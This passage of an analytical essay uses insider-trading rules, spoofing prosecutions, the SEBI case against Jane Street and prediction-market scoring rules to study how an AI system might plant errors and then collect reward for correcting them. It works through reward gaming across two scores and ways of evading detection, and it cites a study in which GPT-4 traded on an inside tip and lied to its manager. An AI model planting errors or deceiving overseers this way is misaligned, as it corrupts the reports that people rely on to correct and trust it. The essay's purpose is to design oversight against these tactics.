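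In the 80% example, an insider who sells at 130 and buys at 110 would have to hand over the profit of 20, while an honest insider who buys twice would keep their profit. Gelsomini finds that the rule makes disclosed trades fully informative in his model, where an insider's orders do not move the price by themselves.

The rule works less well in the example from Huddart and colleagues' model. The insider who sells two shares at 98 later buys at 104, because the purchase itself pushes the price back up. Matching the sale with the purchase shows no profit, so the company recovers nothing. But the insider who buys nine shares at 109 and sells three at 115 would owe 18, even though that sale moves the price from 118 towards the true value of 112. Gelsomini also objects that the rule can prevent reversals that would make prices more accurate.

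Evidence on the rule comes from a few dozen companies where it doesn't bind because they have more than one actively traded class of shares. *Insider Trading* (2019) finds that insiders at these companies beat the market by about 0.15% a day on quick round trips and systematically sold before disappointing earnings. This suggests the rule limits quick profits from inside knowledge, but selling ahead of bad news is not misleading in John and Narayanan's sense. The typical insider may also have little to gain from an elaborate deception, since Cziraki and Gider (2017), in *Perks or Peanuts*, put the median insider's abnormal profit from legal trading at $464 a year.

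For an AI system, a ban on quick reversals would mean refusing to reward it for correcting its own recent claims. Less drastically, the overseer could take back only the reward for returning their belief to where it was before the error, and let the system keep the reward for any further improvement. This wouldn't require proof that the error was deliberate, and a system that made an honest mistake would still gain by correcting it. But if the rule applied only for a fixed time, the system could wait until that time had passed before making the correction. The overseer would also need to treat overreactions differently, because if an accurate warning alarms them more than it should, they will want the system to tell them so.

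## Spoofing: the Coscia prosecution and trading programs that learn to spoof

An insider who sells on good news to send a false signal takes a loss on a real sale. Spoofing avoids most of that loss. A spoofer places an order they intend to cancel before anyone fills it, so that others misread supply or demand. The order can be very large because it is not supposed to trade.

An order book is an exchange's list of orders that nobody has accepted yet. Each order has a price and a quantity. Bids are orders to buy, offers are orders to sell, and the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the spread. A trader can accept one of those two prices to trade immediately, or add an order to the book and wait. Traders can cancel their orders at any time until someone accepts them. They can see how much is waiting at each price, but not who placed the orders. If far more is waiting to be sold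 than bought, many traders and trading programs will predict that the price will fall.

### One cycle of Coscia's program

In 2011 Michael Coscia, who owned the New Jersey firm Panther Energy Trading, commissioned two programs and ran them for about ten weeks on futures exchanges in Chicago and London. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.) In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) describes one round in copper, where quoted prices move in steps of 5. The program offered five contracts at 32755, above the market price, and then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The apparent demand brought in a buyer at 32755. The program then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 while offering 184 at 32770 and 32765. It bought its five and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two thirds of a second and gained one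 price step per contract.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, published a more detailed example in its *Final Notice* (2013). The table shows one round in Brent crude oil, where a lot is one contract.

| Milliseconds | What the program did | Best bid | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bid for 17 lots at 115.86 | 115.86 | 115.88 |
| 23 | Offered 122 lots at 115.89 | 115.87 | 115.88 |
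| 122 | Offered 85 lots at 115.88 | 115.86 | 115.88 |
| 231 | Offered 54 lots at 115.87 | 115.86 | 115.88 |
| 232–234 | Bought its 17 lots at 115.86 | | |
| 257–265 | Cancelled all 261 lots on offer | 115.84 | 115.86 |
| 294 | Offered 17 lots at 115.88 | 115.84 | 115.86 |
| 316–550 | Bid for 99, 88 and 122 lots at 115.82, 115.83 and 115.86 | 115.85 | 115.88 |
| 579 | Sold its 17 lots at 115.88 | | |
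| 593–609 | Cancelled all 309 lots it had bid for | 115.87 | 115.90 |

The program made $340 by buying and selling 17 lots, and to do so it displayed orders for 570 lots that were not meant to be filled. A trader who had bought 17 lots at the initial best offer and sold them at the initial best bid would have lost $340. Honest dealers also try to buy at the bid and sell at the offer, but they have to wait for others to accept their prices. The *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2013) from CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchanges, concludes that the large orders let Panther consistently buy at the bid and sell at the offer.

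Spoofing only partly matches the mislead-then-correct strategy. Spoofers remove the false signal when they cancel their large orders, but they profit from the trades others make while misled, not from the removal. The Coscia case is still useful because a court had to decide when a signal later withdrawn had been dishonest from the start.

### How prosecutors proved intent

Congress banned spoofing in section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors have to prove what the trader intended when placing the order, but not that the price moved. A cancellation alone doesn't reveal that intent, because an order that an honest trader withdraws when the market changes can look the same as a spoofer's. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions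 of a second, cancel 98% of their orders.

The best evidence came from the design of the programs. Jeremiah Park, who wrote them, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, when someone filled part of one, or when the small order had traded in full. In London, a partial fill of the small order did not trigger a cancellation. When lawyers at an earlier deposition asked Coscia why only the large orders had this protection, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that the protection reduced his risk.

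The trading records were consistent with Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders.

John Redman, a compliance director at the London exchange's parent company, testified that traders usually place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Of the traders his team examined in that period, only Coscia cancelled large and small orders at completely different rates. This difference is more informative than a high cancellation rate, because someone who cancels almost everything may just be reacting quickly to news. News doesn't explain why a trader would keep small orders and withdraw large ones.

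A jury convicted Coscia on 3 November 2015 of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, as Pillsbury (2016) reports. It was the first conviction under the criminal spoofing law. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, prosecutors asked for 70 to 87 months in prison and the defence asked for probation. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Why a real order can still deceive

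Coscia's best argument was that his orders were real. Anyone could have accepted them while they were on the order book, and he would have had to honour the trade. Some traders did accept them, and his large orders at times put up to $50 million at risk. He could also cite a 2009 ruling in which a federal court in Texas held that propane traders had not misled anyone with their bids, because they were willing and able to honour them all. Exchanges also allow some orders that conceal a trader's intentions, such as iceberg orders, which hide how much someone wants to trade by splitting the quantity into smaller pieces.

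The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected this argument in 2017. Judge Ripple agreed with prosecutors that Coscia had confused illusory orders with an illusion of market movement. The orders were real, but together they suggested supply or demand that didn't exist. An iceberg order is meant to trade, whereas Coscia designed his large orders to avoid trading. The propane traders had not built a program to place orders designed to avoid trading.

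Coscia's lawyers also challenged the distinction between orders that a trader intends to fill in certain circumstances and orders that a trader intends to cancel in certain circumstances. Most orders fit both descriptions. The court replied that Coscia always intended to cancel, and the program's rules support this. The timer cancelled any large order that nobody traded against, and if someone filled part of an order, the program cancelled the rest. A large order could trade in full only if another trader was faster than the program or accepted the whole order at once. The court's answer works less well for a trader who would prefer an order not to fill but is willing to accept the trade.

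The Coscia ruling is relevant to AI systems that mislead by selecting evidence. A system could defend each of its statements as true even if it had chosen them to create a false belief that it expected to correct later. Evidence that it had prepared the correction before the overseer relied on its first answer would be the equivalent of Coscia's cancellation rules.

### What chance of being caught would deter a spoofer?

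The detection condition for planted errors also applies to spoofing. If a spoofer gains G and must pay a total of T when caught, including the returned gain, the chance of being caught must be at least G/T to remove the expected profit.

The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), fined Coscia and Panther $1.4 million and ordered them to return $1.4 million in profits. CME Group's exchanges fined them $800,000 and ordered them to return about $1.3 million, which counted towards the CFTC's order. The FCA made Coscia repay his London profit of $279,920 with interest and fined him three times that profit, less a 30% discount for settling early.

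JPMorgan Chase settled a much larger case in 2020. The CFTC (2020) found that its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures over at least eight years. JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million, made up of a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million in compensation and $172.0 million in returned gains. Finance Magnates' *California Trader Pays $357K to Settle Options Spoofing Case* describes a smaller recent case, in which Ryan Cole made about $234,000 by spoofing thinly traded options.

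| Case | Gain | Total payment | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia, all three authorities | $1.68 million | $4.5 million | 37% |
| Coscia, FCA only | $0.28 million | $0.90 million | 31% |
| JPMorgan | $172 million | $920 million | 19% |
| Cole | $234,000 | $357,000 | 66% |

Without the discount for settling, the FCA figure would have been 24%. These estimates are rough because they treat the authorities' figures as the true gains and leave out prison and trading bans. If Coscia would have paid $5 million to avoid three years in prison, for example, the first figure would fall to about 18%.

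The figures also apply to a whole scheme, not a single order. Coscia's program repeated its cycle tens of thousands of times. If there were 10,000 cycles, and catching any one of them exposed the rest, a 1 in 21,000 chance of catching each would produce the overall chance of 37%. Similarly, an overseer that rarely traced a planted error could still deter a system from planting them regularly, as long as each discovery led the overseer to review everything the system had done. This wouldn't deter a system that planted a single error for a large reward.

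JPMorgan's main problem was responding to signs of spoofing rather than noticing them. The bank's surveillance systems had raised alerts, CME and the CFTC had made inquiries, and one of its own traders had alleged misconduct. The heads of both trading desks were among the spoofers. According to the CFTC, the bank's brokerage arm failed to investigate properly or stop the spoofing.

The calculation also treats JPMorgan as a single decision-maker, although its traders chose the orders and the bank paid the $920 million. Authorities also pursued some traders. Gregg Smith received a two-year prison sentence in 2023, and FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end* reports a further $200,000 penalty in December 2025. Fining an AI developer is similarly limited because it changes a system's incentives only if the developer changes how it trains the system.

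### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CFTC scaled back enforcement in 2025. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it closed about half of its open matters, merged nine specialist task forces into two, and brought fewer new actions than the 58 it brought in 2024. In March 2026 its new enforcement director named disruptive trading as one of five priorities (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses CFTC Announcement of Enforcement Priorities*, 2026). Two months later, Sidney Lebental agreed to pay $200,000 and accepted a one-month trading ban over alleged spoofing in Treasury futures (Bloomberg Law, *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing*, 2026).

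The CFTC's abandoned case against the energy trading firm Logista Advisors and its chief executive shows how hard intent can be to prove. The agency had accused them of spoofing in hundreds of futures trades in early 2020. On average, the alleged spoof orders made up more than 80% of the quantity at their price level. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025) summarises the defence's arguments that the firm's documents did not support the accusation and that its orders looked like ordinary orders in a fast-moving market. In December 2025 the CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently. No court ruled on these arguments, and the agency's change of priorities may have contributed to its decision.

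Mingran Wang, a California fund manager who pleaded guilty in June 2026, left much clearer evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Parallel DOJ and SEC Spoofing Actions* describes more than 3,000 alleged instances of spoofing over about three years, with proceeds of about $1.3 million. Wang chose thinly traded shares, where a few orders could move the price. He placed the spoof orders through one broker and the real ones through another, often in his wife's name.

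Investigators say they found notes on his computer that contained instructions to hide, randomise his pattern, rotate between shares and spoof less often, even though this would earn him less. The notes also contained a prediction that the worst outcome might be a fine, and that civil charges were most likely. He actually faced up to five years in prison, but that maximum could not fully deter him while he expected only a fine. He also seems to have learned from surveillance to disguise his spoofing.

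### Programs that discover manipulation

Coscia had to think of his strategy and pay someone to program it. Researchers have since asked whether a program can find such strategies by itself when its only instruction is to make money.

Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan began by studying what makes a market vulnerable to spoofing. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Xintong Wang and Wellman simulated a market for one security whose underlying value changes over time. Some traders ignored the order book, while others used it to estimate which prices people would accept. When enough traders used the book, a spoofer following a strategy the researchers had written could push the price in the intended direction.

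The researchers then let the ordinary traders change strategy in response. Fewer of them used the order book, but in most versions of the market some continued because it still contained useful information, so those markets remained vulnerable to spoofing. An overseer may face the same problem with an AI adviser that is usually right, because ignoring the adviser would prevent the deception but also lose good advice.

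In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm to find a trading strategy. The algorithm tested many candidates in a simulated market, kept the most profitable and varied them to produce new ones. Manipulation emerged as the best strategy, although nobody had asked for it. This was possible because the simulated price responded to the program's trades. A program that trains only on recorded prices can't learn to manipulate them, because its trades don't change them.

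David Byrd obtained a similar result with reinforcement learning in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). He first put a hand-written spoofer into a simulated market and trained a second program to recognise its behaviour. When he replaced the spoofer with an agent that learned to maximise profit, the agent discovered spoofing by itself. Byrd then used the recogniser to lower the agent's reward when it appeared to be spoofing. The agent stopped and remained profitable, though it earned less than it could have by spoofing. But the recogniser had learned from only one kind of spoofer, so an agent with more ways to trade might find a form of spoofing that it misses, much as Wang tried to randomise his pattern.

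In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas worked out when a learning algorithm would manipulate an order book. Their algorithm is a market maker, which risks losses on whatever it holds between buying and selling. It can place extra orders that make its other orders more likely to fill. The more willing it is to hold a large position, the more often it learns to manipulate, because an unwanted fill on one of the extra orders then matters less.

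In their model, spoofing is the special case in which the market maker would rather its extra orders did not fill. The other cases are harder for the law to handle, because the algorithm misleads other traders with orders it is willing to honour. The researchers found suitable conditions for such learning in Nasdaq order-book data. They also found that two learning market makers can come to coordinate their manipulation.

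A learning program may also accept losses on its trades if it gains more elsewhere. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Wellman simulated a trader with outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from market transactions. Some of the trader's strategies came from reinforcement learning with a neural network. The trader did worse in the market but more than made up for this with gains on its outside holdings, a pattern that also appears in the case against the trading firm Jane Street in India.

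Traders built on language models, by contrast, can take instructions in ordinary English. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) tested several of them in a simulated stock market with an order book. They consistently followed instructions to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers. This suggests that the prompt could be as important in a future case as Coscia's instructions to Park. The study did not train the traders for profit, so it is not evidence that they discover spoofing.

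A language model's written reasoning could be evidence too. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. It often traded on an inside tip, though it knew its manager would disapprove, and then gave the manager a different reason for the trade. Its private reasoning revealed the deception, but an investigator could not rely on such reasoning if training had taught a model to leave the deception out of it.

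### Proving intent when nobody wrote the strategy

If Coscia had told a learning program only to maximise profit and it had discovered the same cycle, Park could not have described a request for a decoy, and the program might have contained no readable rule for cancelling large orders. The jury would still have seen how rarely those orders filled and how briefly they lasted. Ripple wrote that circumstantial evidence can prove intent and that no single piece has to settle the matter. But guilt under the statute depends on what a person intended when placing an order, and the owner of such a program may not have known it was placing orders so that it could cancel them. An owner who had seen the trading records and left the program running would find it harder to argue that they didn't know.

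In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposes keeping the intent requirement but applying it on a sliding scale, based on how transparent an AI system is and how closely people supervise it. Someone who lets an opaque system trade unsupervised could then be liable without having planned the particular deception. Courts would have to judge transparency and supervision case by case, so a firm might not know in advance how much of each was enough.

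Another option is to judge orders by their effect. The British law that the FCA applied to Coscia covered behaviour likely to give a false or misleading impression of supply, demand or price, and official guidance said that the person need not have intended market abuse. Someone who had taken all reasonable precautions could avoid a penalty. This approach suits learned strategies better, because a regulator could ask whether the developer had tested the program for spoofing. Intent could still matter, because the law excused trading done for legitimate reasons that followed accepted market practice, and aiming to create a false impression was one sign that the reasons were not legitimate.

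A regulator can also punish a firm for failing to supervise. The CFTC faulted JPMorgan's brokerage arm for this and also accused its traders of spoofing. Mizuta proposes a related duty for anyone who builds a trading AI to prevent it from manipulating the market. This approach doesn't require finding an intention inside the program, but it is hard to decide how much testing is reasonable, particularly if manipulation appears only once the program is trading in a market that reacts to it.

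An AI system's overseer has more freedom than a court because it can withhold a reward without proving guilt. The overseer could adapt Redman's comparison by checking whether the system makes more errors on tasks where it expects a reward for correcting them than on similar tasks where it doesn't. A large difference would suggest that the system was planting errors, even if each error looked innocent. The overseer could then stop rewarding corrections without punishing the system for admitting any particular mistake. The test would fail if the system could not tell the two kinds of task apart, or if it learned to spread its errors evenly across both.

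## Jane Street and the Indian index options: losing in one market to gain in another

Coscia misled traders and profited in the same market. A trader can also lose money pushing prices in one market to gain more in a second market whose prices depend on the first. India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accuses the US trading firm Jane Street of doing this with bank shares and options on a bank index. The firm denies it, and the case is still open.

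A stock index combines the prices of a group of shares into one number. Bank Nifty, for example, covered twelve Indian banks in January 2024. A call option on an index pays if the index is above an agreed level (the strike) when the option expires, and a put pays if it is below. A trader who buys puts and sells calls therefore gains when the index falls.

### What SEBI says happened on 17 January 2024

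SEBI set out its case in an interim order of July 2025, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The order's main example is 17 January 2024, when Bank Nifty options expired. The index opened about 3% down, at 46,574, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank.

| Time | What Jane Street did, according to SEBI | Billion rupees |
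|---|---|---|
| 9:15–11:47 | Bought bank shares and futures | 43.7 |
| 9:15–11:47 | Added options that gain when the index falls | 321.1 |
| 11:49–15:30 | Sold bank shares, their futures and index futures | 53.7 |
| Whole day | Lost on shares and futures | 0.62 |
| Whole day | Gained on Bank Nifty options | 7.35 |

The 321.1 billion is a cash equivalent, the value of shares that would gain or lose as much as the options if the index moved slightly. It was 7.3 times what the firm spent on shares and futures that morning.

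According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up, which made calls more expensive and puts cheaper. Jane Street sold calls and bought puts at those prices. Its afternoon sales then pushed down the index, which closed at 46,064.

Trading in the bank shares could cheaply influence a much larger market. Measured in cash equivalents, turnover in Bank Nifty options that day was 353 times turnover in the twelve shares. About 1.6 million traders dealt in the options, while only 4,675 dealt in all three of the top bank shares. Many option traders therefore relied on an index that other people's trades determined. Jane Street accounted for roughly 15% to 25% of the trading in almost every bank share it bought, with the main exception being HDFC Bank, at about 6%.

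If SEBI is right, this is closer to a mislead-then-correct strategy than spoofing is, because the options gained value as the false price corrected. SEBI says it found the same pattern on 14 other days. Over all 15 days, the firm gained 39.1 billion rupees on the options and lost 2.0 billion on shares and futures. SEBI also alleges that on six further days the firm traded heavily towards the close to move the index in favour of options about to expire. The firm could profit from this without a correction, because the payout depends on the closing level even if that level is wrong.

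### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street told its staff that the trades were "basic index arbitrage trading", according to an internal email that Business Recorder describes. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. *More than arb*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that when the market opened on 17 January, option prices implied an index more than 500 points higher than share prices did. Mukherjee (2025) argues that buying the shares and selling the options was the textbook response.

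Option prices in SEBI's own order support this. Buying a call and selling a put at the same strike pays the same as agreeing to buy the index at that strike, so the two prices reveal what level option traders expect. At the end of the first minute, a call with a strike of 47,000 cost 479.90 and the matching put cost 144.90. The implied index was

47,000 + 479.90 − 144.90 = 47,335,

while the shares put it at 46,814. The gap was 521 points, or 1.1%. Seven minutes later it was about 10 points. The index had risen to 47,177, as SEBI emphasises, but the level implied by the options had fallen to 47,187. So the firm was not getting steadily better prices for its options during those minutes, though SEBI could reply that the prices would have fallen further without the purchases.

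Arbitrage is a weaker explanation for the rest of the morning. It normally involves buying and selling similar amounts, so that a move in the whole market doesn't affect the profit. Jane Street's options position was many times larger than its purchases, and the firm added nearly three quarters of that position after those first eight minutes. The gap could have reopened later, but even if the firm had earned the full 1.1% on all 43.7 billion rupees of purchases, it would have made about 0.5 billion, compared with a net gain of 6.7 billion.

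Most of the profit must therefore have come from options that the purchases did not match. These options amounted to a legal bet that the index would fall. A source told Risk.net that the firm ran parallel strategies, so it may have been doing arbitrage and betting on a fall at the same time. The dispute is about whether it also bought shares to get better prices for that bet.

### The evidence on each side

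SEBI infers the purpose from the pattern of trading, whereas Coscia's programmer could testify that Coscia had asked for a decoy. SEBI argues that buying so aggressively and selling everything a few hours later made no economic sense except as a way to move the index. The losses alone are weak evidence, because one side of an arbitrage often loses while the other gains. The size of the options position and the repetition over 15 days are stronger evidence. SEBI adds that the National Stock Exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025 to stop trading this way, and that the firm traded heavily near the close again in May.

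SEBI also tried to measure how far the firm moved prices. It compared each trade's price with the previous trade's and added up the differences. By this measure, Jane Street's morning share purchases pushed the index up by about 49,000 points, while everyone else pushed it down by about 49,200. The index stood at only about 47,000, so these totals can't be how far it would have risen or fallen without the other side's trades. They do show that the firm was buying aggressively in a falling market, which is consistent with either manipulation or hurried arbitrage.

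Jane Street's lawyer, Darius Khambata, has told the tribunal hearing its appeal that the bank shares moved regardless of the firm's trading and rose when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The figures for 17 January only partly support him. Of the eleven shares that Jane Street sold in quantity that afternoon, three rose and eight fell between its first sale and its last. Four of the eleven had fallen that morning while the firm was buying. These figures don't show what the shares would have done without the firm's trading.

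Khambata has also cited two surveillance reports from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by a SEBI department. According to Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, the firm says neither found evidence of manipulation. The reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 17 January and 11 of the other 20 days in SEBI's order. They came from the same authorities that now support the accusation, but SEBI's later team may have looked at the linked markets in more detail.

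Other traders are also divided. *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims* found that market makers sided with SEBI and bankers accepted the arbitrage explanation, while most wanted more details.

### Where the case stands

The interim order barred Jane Street from trading in India and required it to deposit 48.4 billion rupees (about $567 million at the time), SEBI's estimate of its illegal gains over all 21 days. The firm paid the money into an escrow account, which ended the trading ban. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) notes that an instruction to avoid fraudulent trading remained in force. By October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India.

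The appeal has so far concerned documents. Jane Street wants complete order logs, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd" and accused the firm of delaying the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026). SEBI also says the other traders' identities are irrelevant because it does not allege that they colluded. The tribunal heard the arguments and reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI described the matter as still at the investigative stage, so there is no final finding of manipulation.

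### When the loss is worth taking

The structure matters for AI oversight whether or not Jane Street used it. Let C be the loss in the market where people form their beliefs, N the size of the position that depends on those beliefs, and d the fraction by which the false belief improves the price of that position. Taking the loss is worthwhile when

N × d > C.

With SEBI's figures, C is 0.62 billion rupees and N is 321 billion. The purchases would have paid for themselves if they had improved the average price of the options position by the equivalent of 0.19%, or about 90 index points. The options position was 7.3 times as large as the purchases. If the two had been the same size, the improvement needed would have been 1.4%, or about 660 points, which is more than the index rose from its opening level to its high for the day.

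These figures are rough because an option's cash equivalent changes as the index moves. They also include only the gain from better prices in the morning, not any gain from pushing the index down later.

The amounts actually gained and lost give a higher ratio. The options gain was about 12 times the loss on 17 January and 20 times the loss over the 15 days. But these ratios overstate what manipulation could have contributed, because when the market opened on 17 January, Jane Street already had options that would gain from a fall, and the bad news from HDFC Bank might have pushed the index down anyway.

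A trader can also meet the condition by choosing a market where they can move the price a long way at a small loss. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related firms, accusing them of distorting prices with futures trades to make their options orders profitable. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) says the firms targeted smaller and less liquid stocks.

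Taking back the gain may not be enough to deter such a trader. SEBI counted Jane Street's options gains in full and refused to subtract the losses, which it treated as the cost of the scheme. If all of the 7.35 billion gain came from manipulation, and a trader who was caught had to return it and still bear the 0.62 billion loss, the strategy would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above 92%. An additional fine would lower that threshold.

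### An AI system with two scores

An AI system can face the same choice if it loses points on one score for its errors and gains points on another for dealing with the consequences. Suppose a company uses a system to advise engineers on software changes and to fix outages. Reviewers deduct 1 point for each wrong answer, and the operations team awards 12 points for each outage the system fixes. The system tells an engineer that a faulty setting is safe, and the engineer applies it and causes an outage. The system then identifies the setting and fixes the problem, so it has lost 1 point and gained 12.

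Planting the error would be worthwhile if it had more than a one in twelve chance of leading to an outage that the system could fix. Planted errors might also be hard to detect from the accuracy score. A system that planted ten errors in 1,000 answers would still be 99% accurate, and it could gain 110 points overall.

Balancing rewards and penalties within the accuracy score doesn't remove this incentive. In the earlier example, where the AI is rewarded for net movement in the overseer's belief, lowering the belief to 0.2 and then raising it to 0.9 earns 0.4, the same as raising it directly. If the AI also gets a separate bonus of 0.1 for repairing the incident that the false belief caused, misleading the overseer first earns 0.5, while raising the belief directly still earns 0.4. Correcting the error recovers everything the AI lost in the accuracy score by planting it, so any bonus elsewhere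 makes planting it profitable.

The same problem limits the rules that prevent profitable round trips in a single market. In SEBI's account, the round trip lost money, but the scheme was still profitable.

The overseer could make the accuracy penalty larger than the repair reward. A penalty of 13 points would remove the profit in the software example, but only if each error leads to at most one repair. If fifty teams rely on the same wrong answer and each reports its own outage, the system can earn 600 points from one error. The penalty would have to increase with the total reward that depends on the false belief, and the person grading the answer may not know that total. A very large penalty would also discourage the system from giving useful warnings when it is unsure.

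A more direct approach would be to reduce the repair reward when the system caused the problem. But if the overseer took back only the 12 points, it would have to trace more than eleven in twelve planted errors to make planting them unprofitable, almost the same threshold as in the Jane Street example. If it also deducted another 12 points each time, tracing just under half would be enough.

Detecting this kind of strategy requires looking at both sets of results together. SEBI treated four Jane Street companies under common control as one group. An Indian subsidiary made the same-day share trades, while foreign affiliates earned much of the profit on options. Someone looking at the subsidiary alone would have seen a company that kept losing money on bank shares. A company might similarly use one copy of an AI model to answer questions and another to fix outages. If training rewards the model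 for the copies' combined score, reviewers who check each copy separately could see only that one gives slightly careless answers and the other is very good at fixing outages.

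## Prediction markets that pay for improving the forecast

A prediction market lets people bet on whether something will happen, such as whether a product will launch on time. In the standard form, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance. In SEBI's account, Jane Street misled traders in one market and profited in another. A prediction-market trader might be able to mislead others and profit with a single forecast.

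A standard prediction market only works if people want to bet against each other, which makes it hard to run one on an obscure question. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules partly to solve this problem. A sponsor announces a starting probability, and anyone can replace the current probability with a new one. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced. The sponsor pays for the overall improvement in the forecast, so traders don't have to find someone to bet against.

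### What a detour earns

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, favours a version based on logarithms. If a trader changes the probability from r to s and the event happens, the trader receives

b ln(s / r).

If the event doesn't happen, the trader receives b ln((1 − s) / (1 − r)). The number b sets the size of the stakes and is 1 in the examples below. A negative result means the trader has to pay.

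Suppose the current forecast is 50% and a trader thinks the chance is 90%. Moving the forecast to 90% earns 0.59 if the event happens and loses 1.61 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.37 by the trader's own estimate. Moving it to 80% would average 0.33, and moving it to 95% would average 0.35. A trader who makes only one change therefore does best by reporting their real belief. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, a 2012 paper on related rules, says this guarantee may fail if someone can trade both before and after honest traders.

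The payments telescope, so if the event happens and successive traders move the forecast from r₀ to rₙ, together they receive

ln(rₙ / r₀).

A sponsor who starts a yes-or-no market at 0.5 can therefore lose at most ln 2, or 0.69, however many people trade.

If the event happens, a trader who moved the forecast straight from 0.5 to 0.9 earns ln 1.8, or 0.59. A trader who first lowered it to 0.2 loses 0.92 on that move and earns 1.50 on the way back up, for the same total. The total changes only if somebody else trades in between.

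| What a second trader does at 0.2 | First trader's false move | Second trader's pay | First trader's correction to 0.9 | First trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.92 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.59 |
| Trusts the move and goes to 0.1 | −0.92 | −0.69 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| Pushes back to 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.69 | 0.81 | −0.11 |

In every row, the two traders together earn 0.59, because the forecast starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9. The manipulator's extra 0.69 in the second row is the second trader's loss. Planting a false forecast therefore earns more than honest trading only if another trader follows it before the correction. If the second trader were equally likely to follow the false move or push back, the manipulator would average the same 0.59 as an honest trader, but with more risk.

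### When traders' clues overlap

Dimitrov and Sami (2008), in *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets*, studied a market with two traders who each have part of the relevant information. They found that under the logarithmic rule, always reporting honestly is generally not an equilibrium, because a trader can do better by misleading the other and then correcting the resulting error. Sami told The University Record, in *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, that "it could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable."

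*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) combined this work with a separate set of results and showed that the answer depends on how the traders' clues are related. In the basic game, Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Each trader reports honestly at their last opportunity, so the final forecast reflects both clues whatever Alice does first. Their combined expected profit is therefore fixed, and Alice does best by leaving Bob as little of it as possible.

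In one of their examples, traders are trying to work out whether a manufacturer used good or bad materials. About 1% of products made with good materials break in the first month, compared with 10% of those made with bad materials. Each trader has bought one product and knows whether it broke. Once the quality of the materials is known, one breakage doesn't change the probability of another, so these clues are independent given the outcome. Before that, each breakage raises the probability of bad materials, and therefore of other breakages, so the clues partly overlap in the information they provide.

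This overlap gives Alice a reason to report immediately. Whoever reports first can collect the reward for information they both have, and the other's clue then adds less to the forecast and earns less.

Suppose each clue is right 80% of the time and the forecast starts at 0.5. If both traders are honest, the first earns 0.19 on average and the second earns 0.13. But suppose Alice's clue supports a forecast of 0.8, and she moves it to 0.2 instead and Bob believes her completely. Bob's clue agrees with Alice's real one 68% of the time. When it does, he moves the forecast back to 0.5 and takes part of the reward for correcting her lie. On average, Bob earns 0.40 and Alice loses 0.08, even though she makes the final correction.

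Chen and colleagues prove that immediate honesty is the only equilibrium when clues are independent given the outcome, every clue is informative, and different clues lead to different beliefs. This also holds with more traders and more rounds, even if there is no fixed last round.

### When one clue needs another

The result reverses when the clues are unrelated to each other but jointly determine the outcome. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Alice and Bob each see the result of their own coin toss, and the market is on whether both coins landed heads. Alice learns nothing about Bob's coin from her own, but how useful her information is depends on his result.

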